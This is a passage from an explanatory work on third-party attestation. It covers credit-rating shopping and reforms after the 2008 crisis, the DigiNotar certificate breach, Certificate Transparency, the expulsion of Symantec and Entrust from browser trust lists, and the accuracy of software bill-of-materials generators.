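### How sellers shopped for ratings

All of these errors can occur even when agencies are honest, and so can rating shopping, in which a seller consults several agencies and publishes only the rating it likes best. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this practice with agencies that all make honest, unbiased estimates. The seller commissions ratings, sees them privately and decides which to disclose. Investors then bid for the security without accounting for undisclosed ratings.

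Suppose each agency is equally likely, independently of the others, to grade a security one step too high or one step too low. A rating from one agency is then right on average. If the seller asks two agencies and publishes the better grade, that grade is too high three times in four, and the average error is half a step in the seller's favour. With three agencies, the average error is three-quarters of a step.

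Complexity makes ratings shopping worse because agencies disagree more about complex securities. If the agencies' errors are three steps instead of one, the better of two grades is one and a half steps too high on average, and a second rating is well worth its fee to the seller. For a simple bond, the agencies would nearly agree and the seller would gain little by shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that more competition would increase the bias. Having investors commission the ratings would reduce it, but investors could read one another's ratings for free, so there might be none willing to pay.

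*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also allows agencies to inflate their ratings. An agency sets its fee, receives private information about the security and offers the seller a rating. The seller can buy the rating or refuse it and try another agency, and investors see only the ratings that sellers buy. Some investors take a rating at face value. An inflated rating hurts the agency only if the security later fails and the agency loses its reputation. In a boom, failures are rare and trusting investors are plentiful, so inflating ratings is most profitable when sellers are creating the most securities.

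The data support part of this account. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if their sellers had hidden a worse rating from another agency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found the opposite for CDOs. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. When a rival's assumptions were more lenient, an agency tended to adjust its own result upward to match. A buyer who took two AAA ratings for two independent opinions made the double-counting error described in the previous section.

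In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect of competition by studying Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its share rose, Moody's and S&P gave corporate bonds higher grades, and those grades became worse at predicting default. But Fitch's growth across industries wasn't random, and in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between its share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The claim that competition inflates ratings is plausible for complex securities and still disputed for ordinary corporate bonds.

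### "Only an opinion"

The agencies argued that a rating is an opinion about the future, which the American constitution protects as speech, and not a guarantee or advice to buy. They also said that hardly anyone had foreseen a nationwide fall in house prices.

There is evidence for the second point. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes an August 2005 analysis by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Its analysts calculated quite accurately how badly subprime securities would do if house prices fell for three years, with losses of about 17% on the loans, but gave this "meltdown" a 5% probability. Banks that built CDOs also suffered enormous losses on the many they kept, and they would be unlikely to have kept them if they had known what the securities were worth.

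An unforeseen fall in house prices would explain wrong grades that the agencies reached by honestly applying their own methods, but not grades that departed from those methods. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency frequently approved more AAA than its main model supported. The usual characteristics of a deal explained these adjustments poorly. The adjustments were largest where the model supported the least AAA, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the default standard that the agency had set for AA, one grade lower. Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, and some adjustments were probably sensible, but the pattern of downgrades suggests that they were not sensible on the whole.

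Evidence from a calmer period shows that who paid for ratings also mattered. Moody's began charging bond sellers in 1970, but S&P charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued in the years around S&P's change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid, and rose to match them after the switch. The increase appeared only among bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the seller, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, such as the later experiments on auditors' incentives, because S&P chose when to switch, but a housing crash can't explain the result. The comparison also doesn't show which agency was right, and S&P might have been too harsh before 1974.

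The agencies' internal records support this explanation. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published many of them in April 2011 with *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of its two-year investigation. In these records, analysts complained about short staffing, and managers worried that a strict approach would lose business to a rival. In 2006 both Moody's and S&P revised their models for mortgage securities because the old ones understated the risk, but they did not use the new models to re-rate existing securities. Investors kept relying on AAA ratings that the agencies had some reason to doubt. In July 2007 the agencies began downgrading these securities by the hundred. More than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk.

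Such records are selective, since investigators choose the most damaging messages from millions. But the evidence that agencies failed to regrade old securities doesn't depend on which emails were chosen, and for a relying party this failure may be the most serious finding. When an issuer of attestations learns that its method was faulty, it is often the only party able to warn everyone who holds the old ones.

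The argument that a rating is only an opinion fits badly with what the agencies sold. S&P had long promised that its ratings were independent and objective. When the US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the company's lawyers called such statements "puffery", general boasts on which no reasonable investor would rely. The judge let the case proceed. S&P settled in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Moody's reached its own settlement in 2017 for about $864 million. Neither settlement included a finding that the agency had broken the law. The agencies were right that an opinion can be wrong without being dishonest, but investors needed a reliable assessment, and regulators had treated ratings as reliable.

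### What the repairs changed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, Congress told federal agencies to replace the credit ratings in their rules with other measures of credit risk. Bank regulators replaced the ratings in their capital rules for structured securities with a formula based on the underlying loans and on how much loss the lower slices would absorb. The SEC took ratings out of its main rule for money-market funds, though a fund's managers may still consult them.

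The big agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell only from 98.8% in 2007 to 94.15% in 2023, although in asset-backed securities it is now about 67%. The SEC staff point to private requirements. Investment funds and pension plans often name particular agencies in their contracts and guidelines, and some bond indexes admit only securities rated by those agencies, so a seller that wants its bond in the index needs the rating. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, blames officials who "thwarted Congress's intent at every turn". Both explanations may be true, but a law that removes ratings from regulations leaves the private requirements in place.

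Another reform targeted rating shopping. Under an SEC rule that took effect in 2010, a seller that hires an agency to grade a structured security must give rival agencies access to the same information, so that they can publish ratings nobody ordered. A rival that looks at ten or more securities in a year has to rate at least a tenth of them. The idea was sensible, since inflating a grade is riskier when competitors can check it. But few such ratings appeared. The rival bears the cost of the analysis, has no paying customer and may annoy future clients.

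The boldest reform, which made rating agencies liable as experts, lasted only days. When a company sells securities to the public, it files a registration statement. Experts who consent to have their opinions included, such as the accountants who sign the accounts, can be liable if those opinions are materially misleading. Rating agencies had been exempt until Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption. They responded by refusing consent, so sellers could not include ratings in their registration statements. But SEC rules required those statements to disclose the ratings of asset-backed securities, so the public market for new issues stalled. On 22 July 2010 the SEC staff said they would not take action against sellers who omitted the ratings, and in November they extended this relief indefinitely. Investors continued to use the agencies' ratings, but without the expert liability that Congress had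 intended.

Liability and scrutiny can also make an assessor more cautious without making it more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that corporate ratings were lower after the act, but false warnings increased and downgrades became less informative. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by rating all companies slightly lower.

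The SEC now examines every registered agency each year. In the examinations that ended in September 2024, its staff found apparent breaches at eight of the ten. At one large agency, an analyst had voted on the rating of a company while owning its securities. Another agency failed to apply all the relevant methods to one borrower for about five years, although several rating committees discussed that borrower in that time. Two agencies kept no proper record of why they had departed from their models on an asset-backed security. Griffin and Tang had found that such departures were very damaging before the crisis. No court has tested the staff's conclusions, and the agencies had reported some of the problems themselves.

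The SEC's examiners check whether an agency follows its own procedures. The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so it does not assess their quality, and its staff write that registration is not a "seal of approval". American insurers' capital requirements still depend on ratings, however, because the states regulate insurance and Dodd-Frank's instruction covered only federal rules. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, chose which agencies' ratings could be used for this purpose by one criterion, registration with the SEC. The SEC had left users to judge the quality of ratings, and the insurance regulators accepted its registration without checking quality either. In November 2024 the association itself warned of "blind reliance". Since August of that year it has had a procedure for replacing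 a rating that isn't a reasonable assessment of risk, and it has sought a contractor to help it examine the agencies.

The problem is growing with private credit, in which funds and other non-bank lenders make loans outside the public markets. Many of these loans have private ratings, which an agency shows only to its client and selected investors. Rivals and researchers can't compare these ratings with others or track their record, and SEC staff think this increases the pressure to shop for ratings. Small and medium agencies produce more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. One of them, Egan-Jones, issued more than 3,200 in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026). That is roughly one per analyst every two working days. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026)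 reported research that found ratings in this market systematically understate risk.

Egan-Jones has had several disputes with its regulator, the SEC. In 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities after finding that its application had misstated its experience. According to an SEC order, Egan-Jones applied in October 2025 to return to both classes. The SEC declined in August 2026. Another rule bars an agency from rating any client that supplies 10% or more of the agency's annual revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) traced a dispute over this rule to one client's request in November 2025 for an unusually large number of ratings. The SEC (2026) refused Egan-Jones an exemption in March.

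Egan-Jones says it warned about Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers before the larger agencies did. Its press release also lists its SEC registration and its recognition by the insurance commissioners as separate credentials. Under the process the SEC staff described, the commissioners' recognition followed from SEC registration, so the two credentials amount to one check.

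## What happened when the bodies that vouch for websites were compromised?

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser automatically accepts a third party's attestation that it has reached the real bank. These third parties have failed the people who relied on them several times, as the rating agencies did. Unlike the investors who relied on ratings, web users are protected by browser makers, which can stop accepting a third party's attestations on everyone's behalf and have done so repeatedly.

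### How a browser decides to trust a site

A certificate authority, usually a company, issues a web certificate to vouch that a particular cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain name, such as example.com. Before signing the certificate, the authority should check that the applicant controls the name, for instance by asking them to put a random code on the site.

When a visitor arrives, the site sends its certificate. The browser checks that the certificate names the address the visitor asked for and has not expired. It then follows the signatures back to a "root" certificate, usually through an intermediate key that the authority uses to sign site certificates. The root must be on the browser's root list, the collection of authorities that the maker of the browser or operating system accepts. The site must also prove that it holds the matching secret key, since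 anybody can copy a certificate. If all of these checks succeed, the browser opens an encrypted connection and shows no warning.

The attestation is narrow, so a scammer who registers a misspelt version of a bank's domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

The number of possible issuers is a bigger problem. Any authority on the root list can vouch for almost any site, and Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) put the number of companies issuing certificates worldwide in the hundreds. An attacker who wants a false certificate for a bank's site will go to the least careful authority, even if the bank bought its own certificate from the most careful. Suppose a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder in. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. Unlike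 the extra reviewers who made the hospitals in the earlier example safer, extra authorities make web users less safe, because an attacker needs only one of them to fail.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for ordinary websites, for legally binding electronic signatures, and for PKIoverheid, the Dutch state's certificate scheme. It kept its signing servers in a room that staff could enter only with a hand scan and a PIN, through doors that opened one at a time.

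*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructed the intruder's route through DigiNotar's network from about 400 disk images. The intruder broke into the public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make a false certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), described outdated software on the web servers and no antivirus protection on the machines Fox-IT examined. All the signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single user name and a weak password gave access to all of them.

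Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates. The names on them included Google, Facebook, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA and Mossad. The true number may be higher, because the intruder controlled the servers that held DigiNotar's logs and had tampered with the logs.

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it was running again on 19 July, it immediately showed a mismatch. Staff revoked 128 certificates that day and another 204 over the following eight days. They missed a certificate for Google's sites, and DigiNotar's records had no entry for it. On 28 July they found that somebody in Iran had been checking whether a false certificate was valid. DigiNotar did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch government.

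On 4 August, attackers began using the Google certificate on a large scale. They redirected people in Iran who were trying to reach Google, probably by planting false entries in the servers that translate site names into network addresses. The victims' browsers accepted the certificate as valid and gave no warning. The attackers could then read the victims' email and steal their passwords and the cookies that kept them signed in.

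Many of those browsers also checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still good. The server returned "good" 654,313 times. Under the technical standard of the time, "good" meant only that the certificate was not on the list of revoked certificates, so the server returned it even for certificates that DigiNotar had no record of issuing.

The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, and 95% of them originated in Iran. Most of the rest seem to have come from Iranians using foreign relay services. (Prins had earlier put Iran's share above 99%.) The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers never sent queries. These queries gave DigiNotar a running record of the attack, on its own server, for almost four weeks. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that authorities watch such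 queries for serial numbers they don't recognise.

A Gmail user in Iran made the discovery, writing on a Google support forum on 28 August that Chrome had blocked the site. Chrome contained an extra list of the authorities that Google used for its own sites, a technique called pinning, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. The check existed because Google made both the browser and the website. Users of other browsers got no such warning, nor did visitors to most of the other sites on the intruder's list.

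A German government security team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which alerted DigiNotar, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August. That was 41 days after its staff first found false certificates. DigiNotar had still not disclosed the discovery when the mass interception started, 16 days after it. A prompt warning would have given browser makers time to remove DigiNotar before most of the harm occurred.

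### What the auditors had certified

DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that the company's "management system for issuance of certificates" met two European standards. This certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly surveillance audits. The last audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

*De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's internal audit service, examined how officials had used this evidence. All the government bodies involved had relied on the accredited auditor. They gave no real weight to how deep an audit went, although some auditors looked mainly at management procedures and others tested the technology. Auditors always gave notice of their visits. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, normally asked for the auditor's report around August each year and had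 not yet requested the March report when the scandal broke. The interior ministry's policy staff had assumed that DigiNotar kept the relevant systems separate, but one password connected them.

This laundering was innocent. The auditor certified a management system, but by the time that certification reached the ministry, it was being used to support a belief about network design that nobody had checked.

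When OPTA struck DigiNotar off its register of providers of legally binding signatures, the company's bankruptcy trustee objected that no audit had ever criticised the single Windows domain. OPTA replied in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's failure to object to a security measure does not show that the measure meets the standard. The Rotterdam district court upheld the removal (Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2013). However, OPTA did not supervise ordinary web certificates, the kind used against the Iranians.

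### Removing DigiNotar

At first the Dutch authorities thought the break-in affected only DigiNotar's own-brand certificates. On 2 September Fox-IT told them it couldn't rule out false government certificates. The intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so no list of bad certificates would ever be complete. The government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over DigiNotar's certificate operations. Most browser makers that still trusted the company then dropped it.

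DigiNotar was a small authority by world standards, but the Dutch state depended on it heavily. Its certificates secured vehicle registration, property records and a login service for citizens. The Dutch interior ministry told parliament in a letter that there were tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates, and warned that a sudden cut-off could break automatic connections between computer systems (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2011). Officials had no list of which bodies held the government certificates or what they used them for. At their request, Microsoft waited an extra week before sending Dutch users the update that blocked DigiNotar. The delay gave Dutch organisations time to replace their certificates but left Dutch Windows users exposed for longer.

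Notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their signature certificates until they had new ones, but lost the case. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. According to the justice inspectorate, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, the affair occupied the national crisis organisation for two weeks.

The Dutch state later claimed €8.7 million from the bankrupt DigiNotar to cover new certificates and other costs, up from an initial €1 million, according to Threatpost's *Dutch Government Asks for €8.7 to Reimburse Diginotar Debacle*. The trustee told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that there was no money to pay the claim. The sum is a creditor's claim rather than an audited total, and it leaves out what private companies spent and any harm to the people in Iran whose mail the attackers could read.

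### Public logs of certificates

Google could have spotted the false certificate in July if it had been able to see it. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed after the DigiNotar affair and published as a specification in 2013, makes certificates visible by putting them in public transparency logs. (Software publishers now log signatures in a similar way, and some researchers propose the same for claims about AI.)

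The logs use a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different one. Suppose a log has four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together to get AB, and those of C and D to get CD. Hashing AB and CD together gives a single root hash, which the operator signs and publishes. Altering or deleting A would change AB and therefore the root, so anyone who had kept the old root would notice.

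The operator can prove that C is in the log by supplying D's fingerprint and AB. A checker combines these with C and sees whether the result matches the published root. This proof takes two fingerprints for a log of four certificates and only about 30 for a log of a billion. A similar short proof shows that the log is append-only, meaning that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new ones added at the end.

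An authority sends a certificate's contents to several logs before issuing it. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period, normally 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate. Chrome began requiring them for new certificates in April 2018, and Apple followed that October. If an intruder issued a false Google certificate today, as happened at DigiNotar, these browsers would reject it unless it had been submitted to the logs, where Google could see it within about a day.

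A timestamp is itself an attestation, and the browser normally accepts it without checking that the entry ever appeared in the log. A dishonest operator could break its promise to add the entry, or show one version of the log to browsers and another to everybody else. The design therefore depends on outsiders to compare root hashes and test whether operators keep their promises, and on monitors to search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

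Monitoring of the logs exposed improper certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. In September 2015 Google found one for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate during a test, and it reported 23 such certificates. Without the logs, outsiders would have had only that count, but Google's engineers found more in a few minutes of searching. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 for registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones.

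### A year and a half in the public record

Fina, Croatia's state financial agency, runs a certificate authority. Between February 2024 and August 2025 it issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, a network address belonging to the American internet company Cloudflare. Millions of devices use the service at that address to look up the locations of websites. Someone who held a false certificate for the address and could intercept a device's traffic might see which sites the device looked up or send it to the wrong ones.

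Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports Fina's explanation that it had entered the wrong address while testing its issuing process. Most of the other names on the certificates did not exist, so Fina can't have checked who controlled them. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but could not rule it out, because it would not see interception close to a user. It also could not confirm Fina's statement that the secret keys had never left Fina's control.

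All 12 certificates were in the public logs, yet the first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate. Cloudflare operates some of these logs and runs a service that warns customers about false certificates. Its own system did not raise alerts for certificates that named a numerical address. The company also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review the alerts by hand, so it had left alerts off for some of its domains. After outsiders spotted the problem, Cloudflare's staff misfiled two reports before a message on a public mailing list reached the right team.

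Monitoring should be easier for certificates than for almost anything else. A domain's owner knows which certificates it asked for, so it can recognise a false one without investigating. Because of the log, Cloudflare didn't have to trust Fina's account of what it had issued, but the log couldn't ensure that anyone checked it.

The discovery also involved luck. Most programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be in a log, so false ones could have worked without being logged. Microsoft's software accepted Fina's certificates by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not. The blog Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina root involved, yet Fina could still vouch for an address that millions of devices rely on.

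### Why revocation worked badly

Once somebody finds a false certificate, the parties relying on it need to know. Authorities originally published lists of revoked certificates, but these grew too long for browsers to download often. The status servers that replaced them, like the one at DigiNotar, let the browser check with the issuer in the background whether a certificate has been revoked.

The servers that reported whether a certificate had been revoked were sometimes slow or unreachable. Most browsers accepted the certificate when they got no answer, because refusing to connect would have blocked many legitimate sites. But an attacker who can intercept a victim's traffic can usually block the revocation check too, so the check tended to fail when it was needed. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it to a seat belt that snaps when the car crashes. The checks also revealed to the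 certificate authority which sites each person visited.

Chrome dropped routine online revocation checks in 2012. Let's Encrypt, a free service that is now the largest authority, shut its revocation status server in August 2025. Browser makers now mostly collect revocations themselves and send them to users in compact lists. This can be quick. In the 1.1.1.1 case, Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare's warning, and Fina finished revoking the three that were still active about nine hours after that.

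The other remedy is to make attestations expire sooner, so that a mistaken one lapses even if nobody announces the error. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages and to limit how long an authority may reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain. The last column is the sum of the two limits.

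| Certificate issued | Longest lifetime | Longest reuse of a domain check | Oldest possible check behind a valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

A domain can change hands and a key can leak, so a certificate becomes less reliable with age even if its issuer made no mistake. Under the old rules, a browser could be relying on a check more than two years old. The change requires site owners to renew about eight times a year instead of once, which in practice means automating the process. Organisations that update old equipment by hand will find this expensive, and a missed renewal takes a site offline.

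Short lifetimes do less against deliberate attacks. The false Google certificate existed for 50 days before DigiNotar revoked it. A 47-day limit would have ended it around 26 August, after three weeks of mass interception. An intruder who still controlled the servers could then have made another. The limit would have helped more with Fina's longest-lasting certificate, which was in force for 102 days and would have expired eight weeks sooner.

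### Expelling an authority

Each browser maker has a root list of the certificate authorities it trusts, and can remove an authority from it. Through their root programmes, Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft set conditions for authorities, read their audit reports and require them to explain their mistakes in public. An ordinary user could not do any of this, but if Chrome drops an authority, sites have to replace that authority's certificates or lose most of their visitors.

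This makes expulsion a strong threat against a small authority, but it may not be credible against a large one, because removing that authority would break much of the web and users would blame the browser. The threat was tested with Symantec, which Google estimated had issued more than 30% of valid web certificates in early 2015. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more of Symantec's improper certificates in the logs. The inquiry that followed showed that Symantec had let partner companies issue certificates without supervising them properly. Google's Chrome team said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 had been wrongly issued and that they had harmed nobody. Both figures could be right, since Google counted certificates whose checks nobody could rely on, while Symantec counted proven errors.

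Google removed Symantec in stages. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting certificates Symantec had issued before June 2016, and that October it stopped accepting the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Google had required Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016 onwards, which made the later ones much easier for outsiders to examine. In the meantime, Symantec sold the business to a rival, DigiCert, which took over issuing certificates and gave customers replacements. The process took three years from the first discovery to full removal, compared with less than a week for DigiNotar's removal.

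Entrust's expulsion in 2024 was gentler still. Google (2024) announced in June that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from 12 November, and gave administrators a way to simulate the effect in advance. Older certificates continued to work until they expired. Apple's and Mozilla's deadlines fell later in November, according to DigiCert, which stood to gain Entrust's customers. The browsers went by the log's timestamp, not the date that Entrust wrote in the certificate. This prevented Entrust from backdating certificates to get round the deadlines, as Mozilla had caught another authority, WoSign, doing with an earlier deadline in 2016.

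Nobody had broken into Entrust, and its chief executive told customers that there had been "no security implications", as quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. The Chrome team's statement, reproduced in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and concluded that "Chrome's continued trust in Entrust is no longer justified". Expulsion was harsh if missed deadlines and poor incident reports are only administrative faults, but an authority that is slow to revoke certificates over a minor fault gives some reason to expect the same in an emergency. Browser makers can't observe how an authority will behave during a break-in until one happens, and DigiNotar's silence did more damage than its weak password alone would have done.

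The power to expel certificate authorities is risky because a few companies hold it, and one of them, Google, competes with the authorities it judges. Google's own authority had about 9% of the certificates in Unmitigated Risk's count. Apple and Mozilla also dropped Entrust, so Google's self-interest is a less likely explanation for that expulsion. Entrust stayed in the market by arranging to supply certificates from another authority, SSL.com, as Cloudflare told its customers.

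Gradual distrust largely answers the objection that a large authority is too widely used to remove, because customers can replace their certificates as they expire and few sites break. But it works only if the old certificates are probably sound. Entrust's were, and Symantec's more recent ones could be checked against the logs. After a break-in like DigiNotar's, when nobody can tell the genuine certificates from the false ones, keeping the old ones valid would keep the attacker's valid too. Let's Encrypt now accounts for about 47% of certificates in the same count, and no browser maker has ever had to remove an authority of that size overnight.

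## What do software component lists and build records prove?

A web certificate can confirm that a program came from the right site, but a buyer may also want to know what the program contains and how its developer built it. Most developers write only part of the software they sell and take the rest from packages that other people publish. Those packages contain further packages. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components. Build provenance records the source code and build system used to make a package.

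### What a component list contains

In 2021 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, set seven minimum fields for an SBOM. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) explains the purpose of each. The examples in the table describe an invented component of the hospital's ward assistant.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier name | Who makes the component | Example Labs |
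| Component name | What the supplier calls it | dose-parser |
| Version | Which release it is | 2.3.1 |
| Other unique identifiers | A code for looking it up in databases | Its address in a package registry |
| Dependency relationship | What it is part of | The ward assistant includes it |
| Author of SBOM data | Who made the entry | The assistant's vendor |
| Timestamp | When they made it | 3 March 2026, 14:05 |

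An SBOM is mainly useful after someone discovers a flaw in a widely used package, because organisations can search their lists to see whether they have that package. The search depends on the version field. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database for setuptools, a common Python package, and got two known vulnerabilities when they included the exact version and six when they left it out. A buyer without the version couldn't tell which of the six applied.

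Vendors normally make these lists with a generator, such as GitHub's, which scans a project's files for components. An SBOM is therefore usually first-party evidence, and often nobody has compared it with the software it describes.

None of the seven fields records whether a component is safe, whether the program uses it, or how the generator found it. The last omission matters because some methods are much better than others. The generator cdxgen, for example, gives a confidence score of 1.0 to components it reads from lockfiles, which record the exact version of everything a project installs, but 0.25 to components it guesses from file names. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mind the Gap* that all generators record the origin of each entry in a standard way, so that readers can separate declared components from guesses.

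### Several generators, one program

Two generators that scan the same project should produce nearly the same list. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* by running six generators on 3,287 real projects in C and C++, Java and Python. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of matching components by the length of the longer list. If one generator finds 100 components and another finds 40, and 30 of them match, the agreement is 30%.

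The average agreement was 7.8% for C and C++, 12.8% for Java and 10.1% for Python. Wang and colleagues repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the generators, and agreement was no better. Even lists from the old and new versions of the same generator agreed only about 50% on average. A company that updates its generator may therefore see large changes in its component list even though its software hasn't changed.

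The scoring somewhat overstates the disagreement. Two entries matched only if they had the same name and sufficiently similar versions and registry addresses. For one pair of generators on C and C++ projects, agreement was 76% on names alone and less than 3% under the stricter rule. But for most pairs the stricter rule made little difference, and an entry with no version or address isn't much use for finding vulnerabilities anyway.

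Low agreement shows that some lists are incomplete or wrong, but not which ones. To find out, Bhuiyan and colleagues worked out the true components of 600 projects, 200 in each of three languages, using the languages' own installation tools and lockfiles. The table gives the average share of those components that each generator found.

| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
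| Microsoft | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The best generator for Java missed almost nothing, so accurate lists are possible. But a buyer who knows only that a list came from GitHub's generator can expect it to contain most of a JavaScript program's components and well under half of a Java program's. The lists also included components that the programs didn't contain. Microsoft's generator was the most precise for Python, but on average fewer than half the entries in its lists matched a true component.

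Much of the variation comes from disagreement about what belongs on a list. Prado and colleagues ran three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and compared the results with the projects' lockfiles. Cdxgen found 98.7% of the components, Syft 43.8% and Trivy 32.7%. Syft and Trivy found fewer mainly because they leave out many development components, which programmers use to build and test a program but which don't run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components that run in the product and none of the 4,930 development components. But it included development components in projects that used a different package manager.

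Either choice can be reasonable. A hospital that wants to know what is running on its wards has little use for a list of the vendor's testing tools. But attackers also target those tools, so someone worried about the vendor's own systems needs to know about them. Prado and colleagues think both kinds of list are worth having. However, buyers often can't tell which kind they have received. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) also traces many discrepancies to behaviour that the SBOM standards leave undefined.

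Researchers face the same difficulty when they measure accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that Microsoft's generator detected 24% of the components in Python projects, while Bhuiyan and colleagues found that it detected 66%. The two studies used different projects and different definitions of a correct list. Wang's team read the declarations and source code of 100 projects by hand, while Bhuiyan's team installed each project and recorded every component installed with it.

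One generator, ScanCode, found none of the 660 components in the hand-checked projects. Half of its lists contained only the project itself, and the other half contained only information about ScanCode. Yet all six generators filled in every field that the file formats make mandatory, because those fields mostly describe the document (its format version, for example) and not the software. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusion of completeness". A vendor could truthfully tell a purchasing officer that it has supplied a valid SBOM even if the SBOM lists none of the software's components.

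### When governments ask for the paperwork

Governments have made some of these documents compulsory. An American executive order of May 2021 called for SBOMs in federal software purchasing. According to Prado and colleagues, the Cyber Resilience Act will require them from December 2027 for software products sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a list that covers at least a product's top-level dependencies, the components that its developer chose directly. A list could meet that minimum and leave out all the components that those components depend on.

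The choice of generator may also determine whether a vendor complies, without the vendor noticing. None of the three generators that Prado and colleagues tested ever filled in the supplier's name, one of NTIA's seven minimum fields. Bhuiyan and colleagues found the same gap in GitHub's lists, none of which fully met NTIA's requirements.

In 2022 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to have software producers sign a statement that they followed the government's secure development practices. In 2024 the government issued a common form for a company's chief executive or a delegate to sign. The statement was a first-party attestation about the company's methods, and an agency could accept it without examining those methods or the software. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement, arguing that it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of security.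 It left agencies to decide what assurance they needed.

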